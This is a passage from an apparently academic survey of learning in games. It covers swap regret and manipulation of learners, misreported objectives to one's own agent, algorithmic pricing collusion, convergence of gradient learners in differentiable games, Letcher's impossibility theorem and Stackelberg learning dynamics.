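This protection slows learning. According to *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025), the number of rounds needed to reach low swap regret must grow either polynomially with the number of actions or exponentially as the target regret shrinks. Slow learning can also lower an algorithm's payoff. When Xu and colleagues paired multiplicative weights with the no-swap-regret algorithm in a game like Bach or Stravinsky, multiplicative weights averaged 0.70 and the no-swap-regret algorithm 0.36, because the faster learner settled on its favourite first. After they sped up the slower algorithm, the averages were 0.53 and 0.55.

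### Misinforming one's own agent

A user who can't change the algorithm may still control its objective. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, define a game between users who each declare a payoff parameter to their own no-regret agent. The agents play the declared game many times, and the users collect their true payoffs. Declaring the true parameter may not be best, even though each agent works for its user, because the declaration also changes how that agent behaves and therefore what the other agent learns.

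In Shoham and colleagues' teaching game, two honest agents end up at Down and Left. Suppose Row's user declares that Up and Left gives Row 5 instead of 1. The declared game then has a single equilibrium, in which Row plays Up a third of the time and Column plays Left a quarter of the time. Row's true average payoff rises from 2 to about 3.17, and Column's falls from 1 to 2/3. In a similar example from Kolumbus and Nisan, both users misreport and end up better off than if they had both been honest.

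Misreporting can also hurt everyone who does it. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2.

| Costs declared to the agents | Output of each firm | Price | True profit of each firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 |
| 2/5 (the users' equilibrium) | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 |

If only one firm understates its cost, declaring 3/8, its agent produces more, the other firm's agent produces less, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. Both firms have this incentive, so the game between the users is a prisoner's dilemma. In games like matching pennies, the users may misreport in equilibrium but get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

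In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a user who misreports alone gains nothing, because the other agent will defect anyway. If both users declared that their payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 2.9 instead of 5, mutual cooperation would become an equilibrium of the declared game. Mutual defection would also remain an equilibrium, and either outcome is consistent with the no-regret guarantee.

### Which algorithms are undominated?

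A designer who doesn't know the opponent's payoffs can at least avoid dominated algorithms. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) studies a setting where the learner commits to an algorithm and an optimiser responds to maximise its own payoff. One algorithm dominates another if, in the long run, it earns the learner at least as much against every possible optimiser and strictly more against some.

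Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe each algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run frequencies of joint play that an optimiser could bring about. Except in games where the learner has weakly dominated actions, all no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, and every other no-regret algorithm's menu contains it. A larger menu gives the optimiser more to choose from, which may help or harm the learner. They prove that every no-swap-regret algorithm is undominated, while multiplicative weights is dominated in some games. Infinitely many other menus are also undominated, so they suggest starting from the no-swap-regret menu and adding outcomes the learner would welcome.

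Being undominated is a modest achievement, as we can see by comparing a no-swap-regret algorithm with tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Optimiser's preferences | No-swap-regret learner averages | Tit-for-tat averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The usual payoffs | 1 | 3 |
| Wants to cooperate whatever happens | 5 | 3 |

Tit-for-tat does not dominate the no-swap-regret algorithm, because the latter exploits unconditional cooperators. A designer who expects ordinary self-interested opponents should still prefer tit-for-tat.

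### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices among competing sellers can arise without threats of retaliation or a failure to maximise profit, the explanations economists usually give. In the paper's basic model, two sellers choose prices up to 1, and the cheaper seller serves the whole market. Competition pushes the price almost to zero when both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms or when both use common algorithms like multiplicative weights.

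Suppose one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 every round. If the learner charges p, it wins the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1/2. With a fine grid of prices, the learner settles near 1/2 and earns about 1/4 per round. The random seller earns about 1/8, and buyers pay 3/8 on average. In numerical calculations, a better-chosen random mix of prices raises the average price buyers pay to about 0.74. The random seller can't be threatening the learner, because its prices don't depend on what the learner does.

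The same paper proves that in any repeated two-player game, a no-swap-regret algorithm and a fixed mixed strategy close to the Stackelberg commitment form an approximate Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms. The learner can't do much better than best-respond to an opponent whose strategy never changes, and the opponent can't beat the Stackelberg value against this learner. Unlike efficient learning equilibrium, this equilibrium doesn't rely on the threat of punishment.

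This matters for regulators because some economists have proposed low swap regret as a test that a seller isn't colluding. The test works if every seller passes it, but if only one does, prices may still be close to the monopoly level.

### No swap regret for everyone

If every player used a no-swap-regret algorithm, the frequencies of play would approach the set of correlated equilibria in every finite game. Few solution concepts for learning players have such a strong case for being reachable. But a learning-aware player may not want to use such an algorithm.

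In the teaching game, two no-swap-regret players end up with payoffs of 2 for Row and 1 for Column. If Row instead commits to playing Up slightly more than a third of the time, Column learns to play Right, and Row averages almost 3⅔. So the pair of algorithms is not in equilibrium, and Row's best reply to a no-swap-regret player is to stop learning and commit to a fixed mix. Sellers have the same incentive, since one that switches to random prices raises its profit from almost nothing to 1/8.

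This does not settle who learns and who commits, a problem similar to the dispute over roles in Howard's metagames. If both players in the teaching game commit to their own Stackelberg strategies, Column always plays Left, and their average payoffs fall to about 5/3 and 2/3.

When all players use no-swap-regret algorithms, they also lose any cooperation that requires a player to pass up an immediate gain. They can still alternate in Bach or Stravinsky, because alternating doesn't require this. In Chicken, both can swerve in at most a third of rounds, although taking turns swerving in the rest still gives each an average of 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, they lose cooperation entirely. No-swap-regret play is therefore better understood as a defence against manipulation than as a solution concept for learning-aware players.

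Having no swap regret protects learners less when there are more players. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers several learners facing one optimiser, such as sellers on a marketplace whose owner sets the rules. The owner may be able to manipulate the sellers jointly even if each has no swap regret. The paper's algorithms prevent this, but the learners must coordinate on them and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues also prove that no fast algorithms can give the same protection in all games unless Nash equilibria are much easier to compute than computer scientists believe.

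Another response is to redefine regret to include how opponents would have reacted. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) gives conditions under which players who all keep this kind of regret low converge to a subgame perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. This makes cooperation possible again in the prisoner's dilemma, but players may still end up defecting forever.

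## Where gradient learners can come to rest: differential Nash equilibria and stable fixed points

The no-regret algorithms above choose from a fixed list of actions, whereas a neural network learns by adjusting many real numbers, called its parameters. Most networks do this by gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's loss, a measure of how badly it is doing. The program then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With a single loss, this process normally stops where no small change would lower the loss further. When several networks learn together and each one's loss also depends on the others' parameters, the process may stop at a point where some network could still lower its own loss by changing its parameters, or it may never stop.

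### Differentiable games

In a differentiable game, each player controls some real-valued parameters and has a smooth loss that depends on all players' parameters. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues studied such games in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) because of systems like generative adversarial networks (GANs), where one network produces fake data and another learns to tell it from real data.

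Suppose player 1 controls x, player 2 controls y, and their losses are L1 and L2. The simultaneous gradient is

ξ = (∂L1/∂x, ∂L2/∂y).

Each entry is the slope of one player's loss in that player's own parameter. In simultaneous gradient descent, both players subtract α times their own slope at every step, where α is the learning rate. They are naive learners because each treats the other's parameter as fixed when computing its slope. They can come to rest only at a critical point, where both slopes are zero.

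Whether they stay near a critical point depends on H, the matrix of second derivatives:

| | Effect of raising x | Effect of raising y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On player 1's slope | a = ∂²L1/∂x² | b = ∂²L1/∂x∂y |
| On player 2's slope | c = ∂²L2/∂x∂y | d = ∂²L2/∂y² |

When both players have the same loss, b equals c. In most games b and c differ, so ξ is not the gradient of any single function, and there is no one quantity that all the players are reducing. If each player has more than one parameter, a, b, c and d become matrices.

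The single-round prisoner's dilemma fits this description if each player's parameter is its probability of cooperating, p for Row and q for Column, and its loss is minus its payoff. The slope of Row's loss in p is then 1 + q, which is never zero. Row lowers p at every step and stops at p = 0 only because a probability can't be negative. The conditions in this section don't cover equilibria on a boundary, and *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) points out that these need different conditions. Networks usually avoid boundaries by computing the probability from an unrestricted parameter. Row's parameter then keeps falling without limit as its probability of cooperating approaches zero, so the game has no rest point even though play converges to defection.

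### Nash, stable and attracting points

A local Nash equilibrium is a point where no player can lower its loss by slightly changing only its own parameters. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) settle for local equilibria in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* because gradient methods can't reliably find the global minimum of even a single complicated loss.

Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, defined a version that one can check from derivatives at a single point. A differential Nash equilibrium is a critical point where each player's loss curves strictly upwards in every direction that player can move alone. When each player has one parameter, the curvature condition is that a and d are both positive. They proved that every differential Nash equilibrium is a strict local Nash equilibrium, meaning that any small change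 by one player raises that player's loss. A local Nash equilibrium can fail to be a differential one where the curvature is exactly zero. Such cases are rare, and Mazumdar and Ratliff (2020), in *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria*, proved that they remain rare among zero-sum games, where one player's loss is always minus the other's.

Both of these conditions concern changes by one player at a time, while the definition of a stable fixed point covers joint changes. A stable fixed point is a critical point where H is positive semidefinite, meaning uᵀHu ≥ 0 for every joint displacement u. If the players are displaced from this point by a small u, their next step moves them by roughly −αHu. That step has a component pointing back towards the point when uᵀHu is positive, and takes them further away when it is negative.

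A locally attracting point is a critical point that gradient descent converges to from every nearby start, if the learning rate is small enough. The standard test is whether all the eigenvalues of H have positive real parts. Players who start near an attracting point may drift away from it at first before returning.

| Type of critical point | Condition with one parameter each |
| --- | --- |
| Differential Nash equilibrium | a > 0 and d > 0 |
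| Stable fixed point | a ≥ 0, d ≥ 0 and (b + c)² ≤ 4ad |
| Locally attracting point | a + d > 0 and ad > bc |

Papers differ in how they define a stable fixed point. Balduzzi and colleagues required H to be positive semidefinite throughout a neighbourhood of the point, which makes every stable fixed point a local Nash equilibrium. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) required this only at the point itself, to include as many points as possible. The table uses this definition. The 2019 paper by Letcher and colleagues also required H to be invertible, meaning it has no zero eigenvalues.

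If H is positive definite (uᵀHu > 0 for every nonzero u), the point passes all three tests. Otherwise, passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another.

### A circle, a saddle and an unwanted attractor

Let the losses be xy for player 1 and −xy for player 2. This is matching pennies without the limits on probabilities. The only Nash equilibrium is the origin, where neither player can change its loss by moving alone. Since ξ = (y, −x), a gradient step takes (x, y) to (x − αy, y + αx), which multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + α². With α = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. With infinitely small steps, the players would circle the origin at a constant distance. The origin is still a stable fixed point, because b and c cancel and uᵀHu is always zero. Letcher and colleagues wanted their definition to include it because they thought a good algorithm should reach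 it.

Small changes to this game affect whether the origin attracts learners. If we add a small multiple of x² to player 1's loss and a small multiple of y² to player 2's, the origin becomes a differential Nash equilibrium and attracts learners. If we subtract these terms instead, the origin has neither property.

Now give both players the loss xy. The origin is again a Nash equilibrium, but the players could reduce their common loss without limit by moving in opposite directions, for example to x = 1, y = −1, then x = 2, y = −2. The origin still satisfies the Nash condition because the condition covers only changes by one player at a time, which is also why mutual defection satisfies it. Gradient descent works well in this game because the origin is a saddle. The players converge to it only if they start exactly on the line x = y, and from anywhere else they end up moving in opposite directions.

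Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, constructed games where learners converge to a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium. One zero-sum game of their type has

L1 = x² + 2xy + y²/2 and L2 = −L1.

Here a = 2, b = 2, c = −2 and d = −1. Since a + d = 1 is positive and ad = −2 is greater than bc = −4, the origin is attracting. But if x stays at 0, player 2's loss is −y²/2, which is highest at y = 0, so the origin is player 2's worst choice.

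To see why learning still ends there, suppose it starts at x = 0 and y = 0.1, with α = 0.1. Player 2 first raises y, which reaches about 0.122 after four steps. Meanwhile, player 1 lowers x, which eventually reverses the sign of player 2's slope and drives y back down. Both parameters then spiral in to zero.

Mazumdar and colleagues call such points artefacts of the learning algorithm and consider convergence to them undesirable. That is right if player 2 can count on x staying fixed. But if player 2 held y fixed, player 1 would learn to play x = −y, and player 2's loss would settle at y²/2, which is lowest at y = 0. A player that takes the other's learning into account might therefore choose this point deliberately, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

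A fourth example shows another way that a stable fixed point can fail to be a Nash equilibrium. If the losses are x³ + xy and −xy, the origin is a stable fixed point, but player 1 can reduce its loss slightly by making x negative. Letcher and colleagues still count the origin as stable, arguing that player 1's loss would rise later. Player 2 responds to a negative x by lowering y, which makes xy positive and raises player 1's loss by more than the cubic term lowered it. This resembles a credible sanction in conflict analysis, except that player 2 is only following its gradient. The punishment is temporary, since player 1 then raises x again and the players keep circling.

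| Losses of players 1 and 2 | Nash at the origin? | Stable fixed point? | Attracting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xy and −xy | Yes | Yes | No |
| xy and xy | Yes | No | No |
| x² + 2xy + y²/2 and its negative | No | No | Yes |
| x³ + xy and −xy | No | Yes | No |
| x²/2 + xy and y²/2 − xy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How often learners miss the equilibrium

Mazumdar and colleagues showed that in two-player zero-sum games, every differential Nash equilibrium is attracting, because b and c cancel in uᵀHu and only the players' own positive curvatures remain. Other points can be attracting too, as the example above shows. They also showed that in potential games, where every player's slope is the slope of one shared function, every attracting point is a differential Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are saddles, which are not attracting.

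In games outside these classes, learners can miss Nash equilibria and can converge to points that aren't equilibria. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that, if learning rates are small enough, gradient learners that start at random converge with probability zero to a strict saddle, a critical point that attracts in some directions and repels in others. They extended the result to learners that have only noisy estimates of their gradients.

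To find out how often a Nash equilibrium is such a saddle, they generated random games in which two players jointly steer a simple linear system, each with its own quadratic cost. They sampled 1,000 systems for each setting of the costs. Depending on the setting, up to about a quarter of the games had a global Nash equilibrium that gradient learners would almost surely avoid. The frequency depends on how the random games are drawn, but these games are among the simplest used to test multi-agent learning, so the problem also arises outside contrived examples.

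A designer who controls both players can change the algorithm instead. In *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019) showed that several adjusted methods, including Balduzzi and colleagues' symplectic gradient adjustment, can still converge to points that aren't Nash equilibria. Their method, local symplectic surgery, cancels the effects of b and c near critical points of zero-sum games. Under mild conditions, its only attracting points are the differential Nash equilibria. In a test game with three local Nash equilibria and one other attracting point, ordinary gradient descent could end at any of the four, while local symplectic surgery reached only the equilibria.

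This is useful for training a GAN, where one designer runs both networks. It is less useful as a theory of independent learners, because each player's update also depends on the other player's loss.

### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues' 2018 paper introduced a game about two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem bicycle. They push on their pedals with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. They move smoothly only if x is close to −y, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. The losses are

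L1 = (x + y)² − 2x and L2 = (x + y)² − 2y.

Both riders' slopes are 2(x + y) − 2, which is zero whenever x + y = 1, so the critical points form a line. All four entries of H equal 2, so its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. H is therefore positive semidefinite, and every point on the line is a stable fixed point. Each point is also a Nash equilibrium, because each rider's loss curves upwards in its own force.

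The zero eigenvalue makes H singular (not invertible). Its eigenvector points along the line, where both riders' gradients are zero. The points on the line therefore aren't stable under the 2019 definition, and the convergence theorems in the 2018 paper don't cover them because they assume an invertible H. No single point attracts all nearby starts. Gradient descent does reach the line if the learning rate is below 1/2, but x − y stays constant because both riders always change their force by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0), they end at (1/2, 1/2) with a loss of 0 each. Starting from (2, 0), they end at (3/2, −1/2), where rider 1's loss is −2 and rider 2's is 2. The solution concept doesn't determine how the riders divide the losses, which depends entirely on where they start.

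All these rest points are also wasteful, because from any point on the line both riders could reduce their force by 1/4 and each would lower its loss by 1/4. Neither does so alone, because a rider who eases off slightly while the other keeps pushing raises its own loss. In this respect the tandem game resembles the prisoner's dilemma. The shaping method LOLA doesn't solve the problem, since its learners settle off the line with a higher total loss.

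A small change to one player's cost can break up a line of equilibria. Ratliff and colleagues describe two people in adjoining rooms, Betty and Sue, whose heating costs are u₁²/2 − u₁u₂ and u₂²/2 − u₁u₂. Every pair of equal settings is a Nash equilibrium. If the coefficient of u₁u₂ in Betty's cost changes from −1 to any other number, only (0, 0) remains an equilibrium. In the tandem game, a small change can remove every equilibrium. If rider 1's loss contains −2.2x instead of −2x, its slope is zero only when x + y = 1.1, while rider 2's is zero only when x + y = 1. Rider 1 then keeps pushing forwards harder while rider 2 keeps pedalling backwards harder.

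### Letcher's impossibility theorem

We might hope that a cleverer algorithm would always find some acceptable rest point. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proved that none can, even in a class of games chosen to be well behaved. The theorem covers any algorithm that computes the next parameters from the current and earlier ones. Letcher calls such an algorithm reasonable if it meets two requirements:

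- It stops only at critical points. Anywhere else, some player could still lower its loss by following its own slope.
- It avoids strict maxima, which are critical points where H is negative definite. For any strict maximum and any bounded region of starting points, some setting of the algorithm, such as a low enough learning rate, must give it zero probability of converging there from a random start in that region.

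The second requirement is very weak. At a strict maximum, any small move by a player would lower that player's own loss. A reasonable algorithm doesn't have to be self-interested, and it may converge to saddles or to points that aren't Nash equilibria.

Letcher also restricted the games, because learners cannot be expected to converge in all of them. Any smooth dynamics can arise as gradient descent in some differentiable game. Mazumdar and colleagues, for example, mention a three-player game whose gradient dynamics are the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Letcher considered only markets, in which each player's loss is a private part plus interactions that are zero-sum between each pair of players. The losses must also be coercive, meaning that every player's loss goes to infinity whenever the parameters do, so learners cannot keep improving forever by letting their parameters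 grow without bound. Finally, H must be invertible at every critical point, which excludes cases like the tandem game.

The counterexample has two players with one parameter each:

L1 = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + T

L2 = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − T

where T = ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)].

The sixth powers and T make both losses coercive. Near the origin, the losses are those of the circling game, xy and −xy, with x²/2 subtracted from the first and y²/2 from the second, so H has rows (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). For any displacement u, uᵀHu = −‖u‖², so the origin is a strict maximum.

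Letcher proved that there are no other critical points. Rotating the plane by 90 degrees only swaps the players' roles, so it is enough to check the quadrant where x and y are at least 0. If y is 0, player 2's slope is −x, so x must also be 0. If y is positive, player 2's slope can be zero only when y is above 1. Player 1's slope is then positive whenever x is at least as large as y, so x must be smaller than y. With x smaller than y, player 2's slope is positive for every y of 1.5 or more. This leaves only y between 1 and 1.5, where player 1's slope is always positive. A computer algebra calculation confirmed the result.

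The game has no Nash equilibrium because no pair of parameters suits both players. Only the terms xy and −xy change when x or y changes sign, so player 1 always prefers x to have the opposite sign to y, while player 2 prefers y to have the same sign as x. Neither player wants its own parameter to be 0. A finite game always has an equilibrium because players can randomise, but a gradient learner has only one setting of its parameters at a time.

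Any algorithm that plays this game must therefore end in one of four ways:

| What happens to the parameters | Why it is unsatisfactory |
| --- | --- |
| They grow without limit | Both players' losses become infinite |
| They converge to the origin | Each player is at a peak of its own loss |
| They converge to another point | Some player could still improve by following its slope |
| They stay bounded but never converge | Play never settles |

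A reasonable algorithm rules out the second and third endings, so it must either diverge or cycle. Letcher uses "cycle" for any bounded sequence that never converges, whether or not it repeats. All 1,000 runs of existing algorithms with a learning rate of 0.01 cycled. None of the rest points defined above exists in this game, so those solution concepts can't be used to predict the outcome.

### Why a single loss cannot do this

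A single coercive loss always has a global minimum because it rises to infinity in every direction. The slope is zero at that minimum, so a strict maximum can't be the only critical point. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate lowers the loss at every step until it reaches a critical point, so it can't cycle.

In a game, the two players' losses can have minima in different places, so a step that lowers one player's loss may raise the other's. Letcher proved that, in the counterexample, no continuous measure can replace the loss as a quantity that falls at every step until the algorithm stops. This result applies to reasonable algorithms that keep their parameters bounded.

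### Small basins and cycling shapers

Letcher's second theorem answers the objection that the counterexample gives the algorithm no good point to converge to. It changes the losses inside a tiny disc around the origin so that the origin becomes a strict minimum, with H positive definite. The origin is then a differential Nash equilibrium, a stable fixed point and an attracting point, and it is still the only critical point. But the players' gradients outside the disc are unchanged, so learners that never enter the disc behave as they did in the original game.

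Letcher showed that for any reasonable algorithm, any bounded and continuous distribution of starting points, and any probability ε above 0, one can make the disc small enough for the algorithm to miss the minimum with probability at least 1 − ε. Because the game is built after the algorithm and the distribution are chosen, the theorem doesn't give one game that defeats every algorithm. It does show that a unique and ideal rest point may still be a poor prediction of where learning goes.

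The third theorem concerns specific algorithms in a zero-sum game:

L1 = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4 and L2 = −L1.

The only critical point is again a strict maximum at the origin. Ordinary gradient descent moves the players outwards near the origin and inwards when x² + y² is above 3, so they stay in between. Letcher proved that symplectic gradient adjustment, LOLA, its successor SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping) and other more sophisticated methods also stay bounded and almost surely never converge if their learning rates are small enough.

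SOS had seemed the most promising of these for learning-aware agents, since Letcher and colleagues had proved in 2018 that, in every differentiable game, it converges to a stable fixed point with invertible H if it starts near one. The two results are compatible because this game has no stable fixed point. Anticipating the other player's next step therefore doesn't guarantee that learning will converge.

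### Does this happen in practice?

Letcher did not settle whether such cycles arise in the large games that people care about. The theorems show that no guarantee can cover every market, but particular classes of games may still be free of cycles. In potential games, for example, gradient learning can't cycle. Large networks might also have good rest points that attract learners from most starting points.

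*Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) describes cycling as common in GAN training and shows that momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can also lead to cycles in a small test game. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) lists cycling as one of three ways GAN training becomes unstable and describes a training game with a smoother loss that is meant to avoid it. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gradient methods in neural games can cycle or stop at points that are not guaranteed to be equilibria.

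These reports don't establish that GANs have the defect in Letcher's counterexample, because learners also circle in the game with losses xy and −xy, which has a good rest point that a better algorithm can reach. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know whether the game has acceptable critical points and how large a region leads to each, which is very hard to establish for a network with millions of parameters. Showing that a GAN has no Nash equilibrium wouldn't be enough, because learners might still converge to an attracting point that isn't a Nash equilibrium, as Letcher points out.

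Letcher suggests that we may have to accept cycles as solutions. Whether that is tolerable depends on the application. A cycle between two trading strategies may do little harm, but Letcher warns that oscillating predictions in a self-driving car could be fatal.

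## Leaders, followers and conjectured responses

A naive gradient learner treats the other player's parameters as fixed and stops where its loss no longer falls. A player that expects the other to respond follows a different gradient, so it can stop at a different point.

In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed games in which a leader acts first and a follower sees the action before responding. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses an action that minimises its own loss given that the follower will choose a best response, and the follower plays that response.

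The two firms from the discussion of misinformed agents sell at a price of 1 minus total output and pay 1/2 per unit. If one firm leads and produces x, the follower's best response is (1/2 − x)/2, so the leader's profit is x(1/2 − x)/2. This is highest when the leader produces 1/4 and the follower 1/8. The leader then earns 1/32 and the follower 1/64, compared with 1/36 each if they choose simultaneously. In the earlier discussion, a firm also earned 1/32 by understating its cost to its own agent, which exploits the other firm's best response in the same way.

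### The leader's slope

In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) adapted the concept to gradient learners. Suppose player 1 leads with x and player 2 follows with y. Let r(x) be the follower's best response, c = ∂²L2/∂x∂y and d = ∂²L2/∂y².

The follower's slope ∂L2/∂y is zero at r(x) for every x. When x changes, y must change by just enough to keep it at zero, so c + d·r′(x) = 0 and r′(x) = −c/d. The leader's total derivative is therefore

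dL1/dx = ∂L1/∂x − (c/d) ∂L1/∂y.

The first term is the slope a naive learner would use, and the second is the effect of x on the leader's loss through the follower's response. A differential Stackelberg equilibrium is a point that meets these conditions:

- First order: the follower's slope and the leader's total derivative are both zero.
- Second order: d is positive, and so is the second derivative of L1(x, r(x)) with respect to x.

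With several parameters per player, 1/d becomes an inverse matrix and "positive" becomes "positive definite".

Fiez and colleagues point out that replacing 1/d with the follower's learning rate gives the simplest form of the update used in LOLA, an opponent-shaping method. A LOLA agent thus anticipates one step of the follower's learning, whereas a Stackelberg leader anticipates the completed response.

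### Letting the follower learn faster

A follower that learns by gradient descent takes time to reach r(x). In the two-timescale rule, the leader descends its total derivative, the follower descends its own slope, and the leader's learning rate shrinks faster than the follower's. At step k, for example, the rates could be 1/k for the leader and 1/k^(2/3) for the follower. The leader eventually moves so slowly relative to the follower that the follower stays close to r(x) as x changes.

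Fiez and colleagues proved that both players' parameters converge with probability 1, provided they stay bounded, under three main assumptions:

- The slopes don't change too abruptly, and the noise in the players' estimates averages out.
- For any fixed x, the follower would converge to r(x) from every starting point.
- A leader facing r(x) would converge to a single point from every starting point.

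The theorem depends heavily on the last two assumptions. A local version requires them only near an equilibrium, but the players must also start near it. The leader also needs to know second derivatives of the follower's loss, because they appear in the leader's total derivative.

### Zero-sum games and local minimax points

Differential Stackelberg equilibrium works best as a solution concept in zero-sum games. When each player has one parameter, its second-order conditions are d > 0 and ad > bc, where a = ∂²L1/∂x², b = ∂²L1/∂x∂y, c = ∂²L2/∂y∂x and d = ∂²L2/∂y². Every differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game meets these conditions, because a and d are positive there and c = −b, so bc is never positive. Fiez and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games with any number of parameters, every stable differential Nash equilibrium is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. They also showed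 that the only attracting points of the leader's rule in these games are differential Stackelberg equilibria.

This gives meaning to some points that Mazumdar and colleagues had dismissed as artefacts of learning. For example, the origin in the game with L1 = x² + 2xy + y²/2 and L2 = −L1 is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium with player 2 as leader. When each player in a zero-sum game has one parameter, every attracting point is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium under at least one order of play. An attracting point has a + d > 0 and ad > bc, so at least one player's own curvature is positive, and that player can be the follower.

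Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, arrived at nearly the same concept independently. They argued that GANs are sequential games, in which someone picks a generator and then a discriminator to test it. Let the first player minimise f(x, y) and the second maximise it. A point (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if:

- y* is a local maximum of f when x = x*.
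- For every small enough ε, x* is a local minimum of the highest value of f that the second player can reach by moving at most ε from y*.

*Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) interprets the first player as guarding against the worst small change by the second player. In zero-sum games, differential Stackelberg equilibria are the local minimax points where the second-order conditions hold strictly.

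One of Jin and colleagues' examples is f = −x² + 5xy − y². The origin isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the first player could lower f by changing x alone. But the second player would respond with y = 5x/2, which raises f to 5.25x², so the origin is a local minimax point. If both players learn at the same rate, they circle the origin without converging, but they converge to it if the second player learns even slightly faster and their steps are small.

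Jin and colleagues proved that as the follower's relative speed grows without limit, the stable points of gradient learning become exactly the strict local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where the follower's curvature is singular. For any fixed ratio of speeds, however, learners in some games with more than one parameter per player settle at points that are not local minimax under either order of play.

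Local minimax points exist in some games without a local Nash equilibrium, such as f = sin(x + y), but not in all games. A global minimax point always exists if f is continuous and the players' choices are confined to closed, bounded ranges, but gradient learners may not stay there. Suppose f = 0.2xy − cos y and y lies between −2π and 2π. The best choice for the first player, who minimizes f, is x = 0, because the second player would answer a positive x with a y near π and a negative x with a y near −π. But if y is currently π, the slope of f in x is 0.2π, so a gradient learner moves x below zero. This lowers f, because a gradient follower stays near π instead of jumping to −π.

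Fiez and colleagues also trained GANs and found that ordinary gradient descent sometimes converged to Stackelberg equilibria that were not Nash equilibria. Both networks performed well at these equilibria, so a designer has no reason to reject such points merely for failing the Nash condition.

### What fails in other games

Fiez and colleagues warn that outside zero-sum games, the leader's rule may cycle or converge to a point that isn't a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the game with losses L1 = x² − 3y²/2 for the leader and L2 = xy − y²/2 for the follower, the leader's total derivative is 2x − 3y and the follower's slope is x − y. If both learn at the same small rate, they spiral in to the origin, where the follower's choice maximizes its own loss.

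This failure disappears if the follower learns more than twice as fast as the leader, because the origin then repels both players. If the follower always finishes moving to a single best response before x changes noticeably, the leader is descending one function, L1(x, r(x)), so it can't cycle or settle at a peak. But real learners have a finite ratio of speeds, and a follower with several local best responses may jump from one to another.

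Stackelberg equilibria may also fail to exist. In the tandem game, where the losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, the follower sets y = 1 − x. The leader's loss is then 1 − 2x, which has no minimum because it keeps falling as x grows. The leader can always do better by pedalling forwards harder, while the follower pedals backwards to compensate.

### When both players lead

If both riders act as leaders, each has a total derivative of −2 whatever forces they apply. Starting from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, each adds 0.2 to its force at every step. After ten steps, each pushes with a force of 2 and has a loss of 12. The loss keeps growing because each rider expects the other to yield and neither does. They have no joint rest point, even though the game has a line of stable fixed points.

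The duopoly has a rest point when both firms act as leaders. Each firm expects the other to cut output by 1/2 unit for every extra unit it produces. Each settles at an output of 1/5 and earns a profit of 1/50, the same as when both users misreported their costs.

Both firms are wrong about each other in that case. Each expects its rival to respond like a naive follower, cutting output by 1/2 for each extra unit the firm produces, but a rival with that same expectation would cut its output by 2/3.

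### Conjectures that turn out to be right

Economists call a player's belief about how the other's action responds to its own a conjectural variation. The idea goes back to Arthur Bowley in 1924. In a conjectural variations equilibrium, each player's action is optimal given its conjecture. In *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023) describe a special case in which both players act as Stackelberg leaders.

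A consistent conjectural variations equilibrium also requires the conjectures to be right, at least locally. Each player must predict the other's current action, and the conjectured slope must match the slope of the other player's actual response, given the other player's own conjecture. Without the slope condition, every Nash equilibrium would qualify, because both players could conjecture that the other never responds.

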